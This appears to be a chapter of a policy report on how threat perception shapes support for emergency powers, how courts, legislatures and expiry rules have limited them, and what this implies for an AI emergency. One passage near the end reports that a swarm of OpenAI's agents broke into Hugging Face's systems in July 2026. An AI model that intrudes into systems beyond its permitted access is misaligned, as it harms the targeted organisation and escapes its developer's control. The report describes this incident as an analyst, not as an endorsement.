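*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) used a national telephone survey of about 1,450 American adults from November 2001 to January 2002. Most questions made people choose between security and a particular liberty. On detention, for example, respondents could say that the government should hold noncitizens suspected of belonging to a terrorist organization for as long as it takes, or that it should not hold anyone for long without a formal charge. There was no middle option, so some people probably chose a side they only half supported.

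Davis later analysed the same survey in his book *Negative Liberty*. He scored each person from 0 to 100 by the share of eight such questions on which they chose liberty. People scored about 5 points lower for each step up a four-step scale of concern about another attack on the United States, after he controlled for ideology, race, education, trust in government and other traits. Someone who was very concerned therefore scored about 14 points lower than an otherwise similar person who was not concerned at all. Fear of personal danger, such as from flying or opening the mail, made no clear difference once he accounted for concern about the country. This is relevant to claims about national survival, which are appeals to worry about the country more than about oneself.

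Davis and Silver also found that people who distrusted the government were less willing to give up liberties. In Davis's estimates, people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government chose liberty on about 70 percent of the questions, compared with 46 to 50 percent for people who felt threatened and always trusted it. Davis argues that threat and trust reinforce each other, so that fear has little effect on people with little trust. The evidence for this is weaker than for the separate effects, because the term combining threat and trust is not statistically significant in the regression printed in the book.

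Ideology mattered too, but threat lowered support for liberties across the political spectrum. Very worried liberals gave slightly fewer pro-liberty answers than conservatives who were not worried at all. African Americans scored about 8 points higher on support for civil liberties than otherwise similar whites. Davis suggests that many of them saw both terrorism and the government as dangers in the crisis.

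### Fear and perceived danger

Feeling afraid is different from believing that a danger exists. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) measured the two separately in a telephone survey of 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. For perceived threat, they mainly asked how concerned people were about another attack on the country and about biological or chemical weapons. For anxiety, they asked how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.

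About 86 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, but less than a third had felt scared or frightened at least sometimes. Concern and fear also had different effects. The figures below compare people near the top and bottom of each scale, holding their other traits constant.

| Policy | Overall support | Effect of high perceived threat | Effect of high anxiety |
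|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory national identity card | 56% | +24 points | +9 points, not significant |
| Monitoring ordinary people's calls and emails | 31% | +16 points | +7 points, not significant |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | 29% | +23 points | +1 point, not significant |
| More military action, even with heavy US casualties | 72% | +21 points | −14 points |

Anxious people may have opposed military action because they feared it would provoke more attacks. A government that wants public support for a war therefore has to persuade people of a danger without frightening them too much. It can be less careful when it wants support for more surveillance at home, because anxiety did not reduce that support.

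Other researchers give anxiety a larger role. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, the introduction to a book covering public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change, reports that anxiety raises support for protective and potentially anti-democratic policies. Part of the disagreement may come from method. Anxiety and perceived threat were fairly strongly correlated in Huddy and colleagues' survey, so a study that measures only anxiety will count some of the effect of perceived threat as an effect of anxiety. All the anxiety effects on domestic policy in the table are also positive, so the survey does not rule out a small effect. In practice, a warning about a danger usually raises both anxiety and perceived threat.

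### Who changes their mind

Threats may bring out the intolerance of people who already favour obedience and order. Researchers call this disposition authoritarianism and often measure it by asking whether children should be obedient and well-mannered or independent and creative.

Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror*, tested this guess with two national surveys and found the reverse. People low in authoritarianism moved towards restrictive and aggressive policies when they thought terrorism endangered them or those close to them, while people high in it did not become more hawkish when they felt threatened. A simple explanation is that authoritarians already supported these policies and had little room to move. In Huddy and colleagues' survey, authoritarians were about 10 points more likely than others to back identity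 cards and monitoring at any given level of threat. If Hetherington and Suhay are right, a serious threat is politically powerful because people who would normally object to such policies come to support them.

Support also depends on whose liberty would be restricted. Brooks and Manza, in *Whose Rights?*, varied the wording of questions about counterterrorism measures. Support fell when the question implied that the measures would target American citizens, and rose when it mentioned foreigners or people of Middle Eastern background. This supports David Cole's argument that majorities readily trade away other people's liberty. A single figure for public support can therefore hide a large difference between the measures people would impose on others and those they would accept for themselves.

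### How long the effect lasted

Davis and Silver repeated their survey in early 2003 and again between July and November 2004. They called back some of the original respondents and interviewed new ones. The table shows the percentage of first-time respondents who chose liberty on each issue.

| Issue | 2001–02 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent protest | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Racial profiling | 82 | 81 | 85 |
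| Search and seizure | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| Wiretapping | 65 | 60 | 61 |
| Liberties in general | 55 | 50 | 42 |
| Indefinite detention of noncitizens | 51 | 57 | 62 |
| National identity cards | 46 | 46 | 41 |
| Teachers' freedom to criticize US policy | 38 | 47 | 48 |
| Guilt by association | 28 | 24 | 27 |

People became more protective of teachers and detainees, but support for civil liberties did not recover overall, averaging about 59 percent across the nine questions at both the start and the end. Davis describes a noticeable increase in 2004, when 65 percent of respondents chose liberty on most of the questions, up from 61 percent in the first survey. This is a small change over nearly three years. Most people still thought the Patriot Act made them safer.

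Support for liberties changed so little partly because the sense of threat remained high. In 2004 about 80 percent of respondents were still concerned about another attack, compared with 85 percent in the first survey. But the link between concern and willingness to give up liberties weakened to roughly half its original strength.

Trust in government fell much further. Gallup's figure rose from 30 percent in March 2001 to 65 percent after the attacks, then dropped to 49 percent by December. Among people Davis and Silver interviewed more than once, those whose trust fell between 2003 and 2004 tended to become more protective of liberties, while changes in how threatened people felt made no clear difference. This result is tentative because only 275 people gave complete answers. According to a review of Davis's book from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, the influence of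 trust is clearer when he follows individuals than in the national averages.

Polls over longer periods show more of a decline. After a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, the Los Angeles Times found that 53 percent of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By March 1996, another pollster asked the same question and found 32 percent. The Pew Research Center put the figure at 55 percent in September 2001 and 40 percent ten years later. After September 2001, opinion took years rather than months to return even partway. The Patriot Act's first expiry dates fell in 2005, when many voters still felt threatened.

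Brooks and Manza found that support for most counterterrorism measures was largely stable in the later 2000s, and that reminding people of terrorism raised their support again. A government that wants to renew an emergency power can therefore build support by citing an old threat as well as a new one.

### What experiments add

Surveys cannot easily show that a sense of threat causes people to give up liberties. Someone who already wants more surveillance has a reason to describe the danger as serious, and another trait could lead people both to see danger and to favour strict measures. Researchers can avoid both problems by running an experiment in which they choose at random who receives frightening information.

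In *Democracy at Risk* (2009), Merolla and Zechmeister report experiments in the United States and Mexico in which some participants saw material about terrorism and others saw more reassuring material. The first group became warier of other people. They also gave more weight to strong leadership in judging politicians, and sometimes favoured giving a leader more authority at the expense of checks and balances. Support for weakening those checks is more relevant to concentrated power than support for wiretaps is, because a person can accept more surveillance and still want Congress and the courts to control it. However, many participants were students, and the researchers measured their views shortly after showing them the material. The experiments therefore show that a threat can change opinion, but not how long the change would last in a country where people also hear opposing arguments.

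Opposing arguments can change many people's answers. In the 2001 survey, Davis and Silver followed some answers with a one-sentence challenge. Among people who opposed indefinite detention, 43 percent moved towards security when told that it might prevent further crimes. Among those who favoured it, 42 percent moved towards liberty when told that innocent people could spend a very long time in custody without charge. Only 14 percent of those who opposed racial profiling moved towards security when challenged. Many people evidently had no settled view on detention, so their answers to a poll partly depend on which consideration they heard last. Early polls are therefore also a poor guide to whether the public would accept a particular law after months of debate.

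### The pandemic experiment

The largest study of this kind, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), concerned Covid-19 and drew on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Respondents said how far they agreed that they were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis to protect the health of the whole society. Early in the pandemic, about 61 percent of Americans were willing, compared with more than 80 percent of people in China and 42 percent in Japan.

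The experiment covered a smaller group of countries: France, Germany, Italy, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In March and April 2020, a random half of the participants there read how quickly an uncontrolled virus spreads, how it could overwhelm hospitals, and how public health measures could slow it. The information made them more worried about health, and the researchers used this to estimate what a given increase in worry does to opinion. For an increase of one standard deviation, a common statistical unit that here represents a large change in worry, they estimated that:

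- willingness to sacrifice one's own rights rose by 16 percentage points
- support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures rose by about 14 points
- interest in downloading a contact-tracing app rose by 22 points
- people would accept phone tracking of the sick if it saved 38 of every 100 lives that the disease would otherwise take, instead of 49

The second result is the most relevant to emergency powers, because one of the questions behind it asked whether people would suspend democratic procedures and give the president or prime minister more power so that the government could act quickly. The interest in the app suggests that the change went beyond answers to abstract questions, although asking for a link is a small commitment.

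These estimates probably exaggerate what a few screens of information can do, because reading them probably didn't raise most people's worry by a full standard deviation. The information also explained why restrictions work, so some participants may have accepted limits on liberty because they expected the limits to save lives, not because they were more afraid. Alsan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using weekly changes in local COVID-19 deaths instead of the experiment. In that analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in worry raised willingness to sacrifice rights by 10.5 points. A rise in deaths frightens people without explaining public health policy, so this smaller estimate may be closer to the effect of worry alone.

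The experiment measured immediate opinions, while the weekly surveys show how opinions changed. Willingness to give up rights fell between March and mid-June 2020 as infections and worry declined. The decline was faster than any change in Davis and Silver's surveys, perhaps because people could see cases falling every week but could not see whether terrorists were planning another attack. The relationship between worry and willingness stayed about the same, so the public was ready to accept restrictions again if the danger returned.

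People with lower incomes or less education were less willing to give up rights, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. They were also more protective of liberties after September 2001, in a very different crisis. Supporters of the governing party were about 4 points more willing than other people, which fits Davis and Silver's finding about trust.

### What this suggests about AI

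In mid-2025, YouGov found that about four in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. In a Gallup survey that spring, about four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A similar share wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Many Americans evidently accept part of both the race framing and the catastrophe framing, and do not think competition with other countries justifies dropping the rules.

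These answers are weak evidence of how the public views emergency powers. A person who wants safety rules may expect Congress to write them, a regulator to apply them and courts to review them, and may still oppose giving the president direct control of frontier AI developers.

The older studies give reasons to expect both more and less public resistance to an AI emergency than to past ones. People are more willing to restrict others' liberties than their own, and many AI measures would fall on a few large companies, foreign researchers or buyers of advanced chips, so most voters would lose no liberty they could easily notice. Both framings also describe a danger to the whole country or to humanity, and concern for the country had the clearer effect after September 2001.

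Low trust in government would make it harder to win public support for emergency powers to deal with AI. In late 2001, when the federal government sought new powers, about half of Americans or more trusted it to do what is right most of the time. Only around a fifth did in Pew's polls of the mid-2020s. If Davis and Silver are right, many people would now resist giving it more power even if they believed the warning about AI. A major attack could raise trust quickly, as it did in 2001, but a forecast of danger may not.

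An experiment could test these expectations by randomly assigning people to read that China might win the AI race, that advanced AI might escape human control, or something unrelated to AI. Malhotra and Popp (2012) used a similar approach for terrorism in *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies*. They changed how likely Americans thought another attack was, then measured their support for related policies. An AI version would need about 1,600 people in each group, or nearly 5,000 altogether, to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points.

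The questions should describe specific powers, such as letting the president order a company to stop training a model or hand it over to the government. Half of each group would read that the president could act alone and for as long as he thought necessary, and the other half that Congress had to approve the order and that it would expire after 90 days. If a warning raised support equally for both versions, people would accept the measure without caring much who controlled it. If it raised support only for the limited version, a frightened public would still want the checks that emergency powers tend to weaken. The researchers should then give everyone a counterargument and ask again several weeks later, because an effect that disappears within a month could help pass an emergency law but would not explain why voters let the law continue.

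## Rulings, votes and expiry dates: what has ended or limited emergency powers

Emergency powers often outlast the public fear that helped create them. In a democracy, a court or legislature usually has to end them, unless lawmakers wrote an expiry date into the original law. American courts have a poor reputation for ending such powers, but it rests largely on a few famous cases such as *Korematsu*.

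### How war affects the Supreme Court

Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) ran the first large statistical test of that reputation in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*. Most American lawyers believed that the Court restricts liberties more readily in wartime, a view the researchers call the crisis thesis. A minority believed that judges protect liberties more carefully during war. Both sides had argued mainly from selected cases.

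A simple comparison of wartime and peacetime rulings would mislead, because the justices of the Vietnam years were far more liberal than those of the Gulf War. Epstein, Ho and colleagues, in *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a shorter account of the same research, explain how they dealt with this:

1. They collected every case about rights and liberties that the Court decided in its terms from 1941 to 2001, 3,344 in all, and recorded whether the person claiming a right won.
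2. They marked the cases that the Court heard during the Second World War or the wars in Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf and Afghanistan. These made up 23 percent of the total.
3. They matched wartime cases with peacetime cases that were similar in other ways, such as how liberal the justices were, how the lower court had ruled, how important the case was and when the Court decided it.
4. They treated the remaining difference in success rates as the effect of war.

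During wartime, a person's chance of winning a rights case unrelated to the war fell by about 10 percentage points. People claiming rights have won about 49 percent of the time since 1953, so a fall of that size would mean losing about one in five of the cases they would otherwise win. Claims about free speech, race discrimination and sex discrimination were all less likely to succeed. The effect was consistent during the Second World War and small during the Vietnam War. Levey (2013) found a similar shift after September 2001, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms.

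Surprisingly, among the 62 cases that arose directly from a war, such as those about the draft or war protests, Epstein and colleagues detected no difference between those that reached the Court during the fighting and those that reached it afterwards. They suggest that in these cases the justices ask whether Congress authorized what the executive did, rather than weighing liberty against security. The Court's wartime ruling for Mitsuye Endo fits this idea, because it was based on the lack of a law authorizing her detention.

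But 62 cases are too few to rule out an effect. Even if they were split evenly between war and peace, chance could produce a gap of 25 percentage points, so a 10-point effect could easily go unnoticed. Similar results during and after a war also do not mean that the Court protected rights well at either time. In cases from 1933 to 2007 that involved the federal government or the president, the justices were about 8 points more likely to side with the president during a major war.

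### Milligan and Youngstown

In October 1864, soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the Civil War. A military court sentenced him to hang for conspiring to start an uprising. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open, as they were in Indiana. The ruling stated the principle strongly, but it came almost a year after the main Confederate army surrendered. Justice David Davis admitted in his opinion that the "temper of the times" had not allowed calm discussion during the war. Epstein and colleagues note that some scholars discount *Milligan* for this reason.

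During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that a loss of steel would endanger the troops. Fifty-five days later, while the war was still going on, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no power to do so. Truman gave the mills back and the workers went on strike.

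Justice Robert Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, wrote the opinion that later courts have relied on most. He measured a president's power by what Congress had done:

- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, and a court should overrule him only if the whole federal government lacks the power.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
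- **The action goes against the will of Congress.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he must rely on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress, which had considered and rejected this kind of seizure in 1947 and set up other ways to handle strikes. A judge using Jackson's scheme does not have to decide how dangerous the situation is. That makes it easier to overrule a president in wartime, but the scheme gives little protection against a president who acts under a broad law that Congress passed years earlier.

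### Tariffs, deportations and troops in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second term produced an unusual number of tests of emergency powers. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA, the emergency law behind most American sanctions, does not let a president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. The majority answered that regulating imports is different from taxing them, that Congress has always granted tariff powers explicitly, and that no president had claimed such a power under IEEPA in the law's nearly fifty years.

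The government also asked the justices to read emergency laws generously. Chief Justice John Roberts refused, quoting Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency, and the government maintained that no court could. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the ruling affected more than $130 billion in tariffs already collected and that the administration imposed replacements within hours. The president had lost a power with no limits on rate or duration, so the administration used Section 122 of a 1974 trade law, which limits such tariffs to 15 percent and 150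 days unless Congress extends them.

The dispute over deportations ended less clearly. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". In March 2025 Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States. The next day the government flew more than a hundred Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador and did not turn the planes around when a judge ordered it to.

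In April the Supreme Court ruled five to four that detainees had to challenge their removal in the district where the government was holding them. It also required the government to warn them in time to do so. When officials seemed about to deport another group from northern Texas, the justices blocked the deportations shortly before 1 a.m. on a Saturday.

A divided panel of three appeals judges went further that September, finding no war, invasion or predatory incursion even on the government's own account of the facts (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025, *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*). The full appeals court set this ruling aside and heard the case again. In August 2026 it dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the proclamation was lawful. Chief Judge Elrod explained that the government had meanwhile used ordinary immigration law to deport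 all three men who brought the case, so the court could do nothing for them (Elrod, 2026, *W.M.M. v. Trump*). Judge James Ho wanted to uphold the proclamation because he thinks judges should defer when a president declares an invasion.

The legal scholar Steve Vladeck considers the outcome a practical defeat for the administration, since nobody is known to have been removed under the Act after those first flights. He also thinks the government deliberately ended the case to avoid losing it. If so, the tactic resembles the release of Yaser Hamdi in 2004, which spared the government a hearing on its evidence. Ending the case leaves no binding precedent against a president trying the same thing again.

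In October 2025 Trump took control of 300 members of the Illinois National Guard, a reserve force that normally answers to the state's governor, to protect immigration officers in and around Chicago. He relied on a law that allows this when a president is "unable with the regular forces" to carry out federal law. The government read "regular forces" to mean civilian federal officers. In December a majority of the Supreme Court concluded in an unsigned order, *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), that the phrase probably meant the regular military. On that reading, presidents will rarely be able to use this power, because another law generally forbids the military to enforce the law at home.

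The order was provisional, and it left open whether courts can review a president's findings about local conditions. Lower courts had disagreed about how far to trust those findings. The government's *Trump v. Illinois Stay Application* (2025) cites an appeals court in California that deferred exceptionally strongly to the president's judgement. Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025) reported that the December order had divided the Supreme Court's conservatives. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but warned that presidents might now send regular troops instead. On 31 December Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

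These cases count against the idea that American judges defer whenever a president declares an emergency. They are a weaker test of whether judges defer when the public feels in danger, because few Americans feared trade deficits or protests in Chicago as they had feared Japan in 1942 or al-Qaeda in 2001. The Supreme Court also never questioned the president's description of the danger. Two of the three appeals judges rejected his claim of an invasion and the third dissented, but their ruling no longer stands.

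The rulings leave Posner and Vermeule's case for deference mostly intact, because it rests on the executive's better knowledge of threats, and judges don't need secret intelligence to interpret the word "regulate". But the rulings do show that a president can lose in court without any judge having to call the emergency false, if Congress wrote the law narrowly enough.

The courts' speed varied greatly. The justices blocked the Texas deportations within two days of the detainees' first request. They took 80 days to act on the Guard deployment and about a year to end the tariffs, which importers had to pay in the meantime.

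### South Korea's six hours of martial law

A legislature can act faster than most courts if it has the power to end an emergency by itself. South Korea's constitution gives the National Assembly that power. If a majority of all its 300 members demands an end to martial law, the president must comply and has no veto.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. His opponents controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his budget and impeaching his officials. He accused them of activities against the state and said he had to protect the country from communist forces.

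| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| 11:48 p.m. | Helicopters begin landing special forces at the Assembly |
| 12:34 a.m. | Soldiers break windows to enter the main building |
| 12:48 a.m. | The speaker opens a session |
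| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it, and the cabinet agrees minutes later |

Police had closed the gates, so some members climbed over the fence, including the speaker and the opposition leader. Staff piled up furniture to slow the soldiers down. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the outcome to the staff, the crowds that quickly gathered outside, and hesitation within the security forces.

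The members had 39 more votes than the 151 they needed, and 18 members of Yoon's own party joined the vote. If the soldiers had sealed the building an hour earlier, the constitutional rule would have been useless, because it works only if members can meet. After the vote, Yoon took nearly three and a half hours to give way.

In securitization theory's terms, Yoon claimed an existential threat and his audience rejected the claim. It helped that the constitution made clear whose refusal counted. In the United States, by contrast, a president can veto a similar vote by Congress because of the *Chadha* ruling.

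Most of Yoon's party boycotted the first attempt to impeach him, which failed on 7 December. A week later 204 members voted to impeach, four more than the required two thirds. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to five years in prison for obstructing his arrest and related offences. In February another panel of judges sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and gave his former defence minister 30 years. Yoon appealed.

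Such penalties may do more than the Assembly's vote to deter the next president, because a president who expects no punishment if a declaration fails has reason to try one. They are also the kind of accountability that Gross wants for officials who break the law in a crisis, although Yoon insisted his declaration was lawful.

### What American states changed after COVID-19

During the pandemic, many US governors used emergency powers under state law to close businesses and schools for months, and several state legislatures could not easily stop them. In June 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that the resolution needed his approval, the same obstacle that *Chadha* had created for Congress.

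In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and so that simple majorities in both chambers can end one sooner without the governor's signature. The next month, the legislature ended the pandemic emergency.

The new rule soon ended a different emergency. Wolf had declared it in January 2018 over opioid deaths and kept renewing it. Legislative leaders declined to extend it in August 2021, although overdose deaths remained very high. Ordinary laws and a regular budget may suit a long-lasting problem better than emergency powers do, but the lapse also shows that an expiry date takes effect whether or not the danger has passed.

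Kentucky limited many of its governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless the legislature consented to a longer period, and Ohio limited an emergency to 90 days. When Michigan's legislature refused to extend the state's emergency, the governor relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. The state's supreme court struck down that law in October 2020.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that these reforms came only after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms needlessly partisan. Republican legislatures did impose most of them on Democratic governors. In Ohio, however, Republican legislators overrode a Republican governor's veto.

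### Ackerman's rising majorities

Regular votes are a weak limit if they become routine, as they did for much of Section 215's history. To prevent this, Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes requiring larger majorities as an emergency continues. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had time to vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months, and later renewals would require 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

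In a chamber of 435 members, the size of the US House of Representatives, the rule would work as follows if every member voted:

| Vote | Share required | Votes to continue | Votes to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | More than half | 218 | 218 |
| First renewal | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 348 | 88 |

Past votes suggest how much Ackerman's rule would change. The Patriot Act received 357 votes in the House in October 2001, enough to pass even at 80 percent. The rule would not have restrained Congress in the weeks after the attacks, and Ackerman did not intend it to. But the 235 House votes to renew Section 702 in April 2026 would have fallen short of 60 percent. Only 182 representatives voted to keep Trump's border emergency in February 2019, so it would have failed at the first approval. Members might vote differently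 under different rules.

Under Ackerman's rising threshold, emergency powers lapse if legislators do nothing, whereas they usually continue. In the House, 88 opponents could eventually end an emergency under his rule, while the National Emergencies Act lets 146 supporters keep one in force. An executive who expected to need the powers for long would therefore have to treat the opposition well and share information with it from the beginning.

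Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, two American constitutional scholars, rejected Ackerman's plan in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They doubted that anyone can neatly separate an emergency from normal constitutional life, especially with a threat like terrorism, which has no clear start or end. They also feared what would happen inside a separate emergency regime, in which Ackerman would have let the government detain suspects for weeks on less evidence than usual, with compensation for the innocent. Tribe and Gudridge wanted officials and judges to keep arguing from ordinary constitutional principles during a crisis, case by case, instead of setting some aside because enough legislators had voted to.

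The critics' objection is strongest in the first months of an emergency, when frightened majorities are large and the voting thresholds are low. It is weaker as an account of what judges do, since the ordinary constitutional arguments the critics trust failed to protect Korematsu. A defender of Ackerman could say that counting votes is at least more predictable.

Two other problems seem harder to solve. A minority could block the extension of emergency powers that the country still needs, as 88 members might do in the second year of an invasion. A government could also avoid the rule by putting its emergency powers into an ordinary law, as France did in 2017 with a simple majority. In the United States, a later Congress could repeal Ackerman's thresholds by simple majority unless they were part of the Constitution.

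### Limits written in advance for an AI emergency

Because of its complaint about the pandemic reforms, Cato proposed limits on AI emergencies in October 2026, before any governor had declared one. It pointed out that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. Declaring a disaster can let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. California, home to most of the leading American AI developers, gives its governor powers like these with no fixed end date.

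The proposal has three main parts:

- **An objective trigger.** Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough. A governor would need verifiable findings, for instance from a technical body, independent of the company involved, that AI had disrupted the power grid.
- **Approval by the legislature.** A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless legislators ratified it.
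- **Limits on duration and scope.** Each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property or suspending unrelated laws.

Cato generally opposes regulation, and its fear that "panicked" opinion will drive policy reflects that. Someone who takes AI risk seriously could still support its proposals, because they concern how a governor gets and keeps emergency powers, not whether the danger is real. They would not bind a president, who would act under federal law.

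An AI crisis may move faster than any vote. Cato replies that a governor could still act in the first hours, and that the vote would decide only whether the powers continue. This is a good answer for a crisis that lasts for weeks. South Korea's Assembly took little more than two and a half hours to vote, but its members could reach the building and follow events on their phones. An attack that disabled power and communications might prevent legislators from doing either.

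State legislatures also have the difficulty that many are out of session for most of the year. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back. A governor who wants to keep emergency powers has a reason to call legislators back if the emergency ends unless they approve it, but a reason not to if it continues until they object.

Thirty-five state constitutions also have "continuity of government" clauses from the Cold War, which give legislatures special powers to keep the state running after a catastrophe. The federal template for these clauses referred to disasters caused by enemy attack. It is unclear whether that wording covers an AI system that damages a state's infrastructure without orders from any enemy, and legislatures have used the clauses too rarely for courts to settle their meaning. States could clarify the clauses now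 and also decide how legislators would vote if they could not meet.

Requiring an independent finding may delay emergency powers more than requiring a vote. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. On that timetable, legislators with 14 days to decide would have voted without the independent finding that Cato wants. A law could accept a provisional finding for the first vote and require a full one for the second.

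A more basic weakness of expiry dates is that they cannot undo irreversible actions. A company can restart its data centre when a shutdown order expires, but if officials have used their powers to copy its most capable model, the government still has the copy after the emergency ends. In a crisis that lasts only hours, the executive may finish acting before anyone votes, so the list of permitted actions matters more than the time limit.

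The need for speed is a reason to let an executive act alone against an AI system that is already causing damage. It does not justify acting alone in a race with China that lasts for years, because legislators would have time to vote on each new power.

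## Events so far: how governments have used existential claims about AI

By early December 2026 no American president had declared a national emergency over AI itself, though three existing emergencies applied to it indirectly. Biden used the first, declared in 2015 over foreign hackers, for his 2023 order on cloud computing. He declared the second in August 2023 over Chinese progress in AI, computer chips and quantum computing, and Trump declared the third in January 2025 over energy. But the government took its most forceful steps against an AI company under ordinary laws that require no emergency.

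### Racing China

In the August 2023 order, Biden invoked IEEPA over Chinese advances in technologies with military uses. This let the Treasury forbid some American investments in Chinese AI companies and require notice of others. In December 2025 Congress wrote similar controls into the annual defence law, so they can outlast the emergency, as France's police powers did in 2017.

In the energy declaration of 20 January 2025, Trump wrote that the country's energy shortage would soon get much worse because of demand from "the next generation of technology", though he did not name AI. A day later he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres, and promised to use emergency declarations to help get them built.

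The declaration required agencies to use any emergency authority they held to speed up permits for energy projects. In April 2025 the Interior Department cut environmental reviews, which can take a year or two, to between 14 and 28 days. Wind and solar power did not qualify, which is hard to explain if the aim was to get electricity quickly. In a further order the same month, Trump blamed rising electricity demand partly on AI data centres and told the Energy Department to make more use of a 1935 law that lets it keep power stations running in a shortage. In May, eight days before the owner of a Michigan coal plant planned to close it, the department ordered the plant to stay open. It renewed the order when it expired after 90 days.

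In February 2025, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending the energy emergency. Fifteen states sued that May, arguing that a country producing record amounts of oil and gas had no energy emergency. Officials can foresee data centres' large demand for new electricity years ahead, so Congress has time to legislate for it. The emergency shifted authority from state utility planners and the ordinary environmental review process to federal officials. It gave the government no control over AI developers, who stood to gain from it.

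In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He said the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The Energy Department was to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research, and to demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. The order invoked no emergency power and depended on money from Congress. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission has published deadlines and private partners.

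A month later, Trump tried to take power over AI regulation from the states. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI developers need "a central source of approval" instead of fifty. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones and to link federal broadband money to each state's AI rules. The order exempted some laws, including those on child safety. A state legislature considering an AI bill now had to weigh the risk of a lawsuit and of losing a grant.

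### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets a president direct private industry towards national defence. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, with seven parts called titles. Four of them, which covered requisitioning property, controlling wages and prices, settling labour disputes and restricting credit, lapsed in 1953. Three remain:

- Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets him control how scarce materials are distributed.
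- Title III provides loans, purchases and other incentives to expand the production of critical goods.
- Title VII covers several subjects. It allows voluntary agreements with industry and lets the government demand information from companies.

A president can use the DPA without declaring an emergency. Congress has also widened the meaning of "national defense" to include disaster preparation and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Associated Press lists non-military uses such as keeping gas and electricity flowing to California during an energy crisis, supplying Puerto Rico after a hurricane in 2017, and speeding up the production of baby formula in 2022. The Act's history fits Higgs's ratchet only in part, because its harshest powers ended within three years while the rest spread to new purposes. Most of the remaining powers have an end date, which Congress has repeatedly extended.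 As of early 2026, that date was 30 September.

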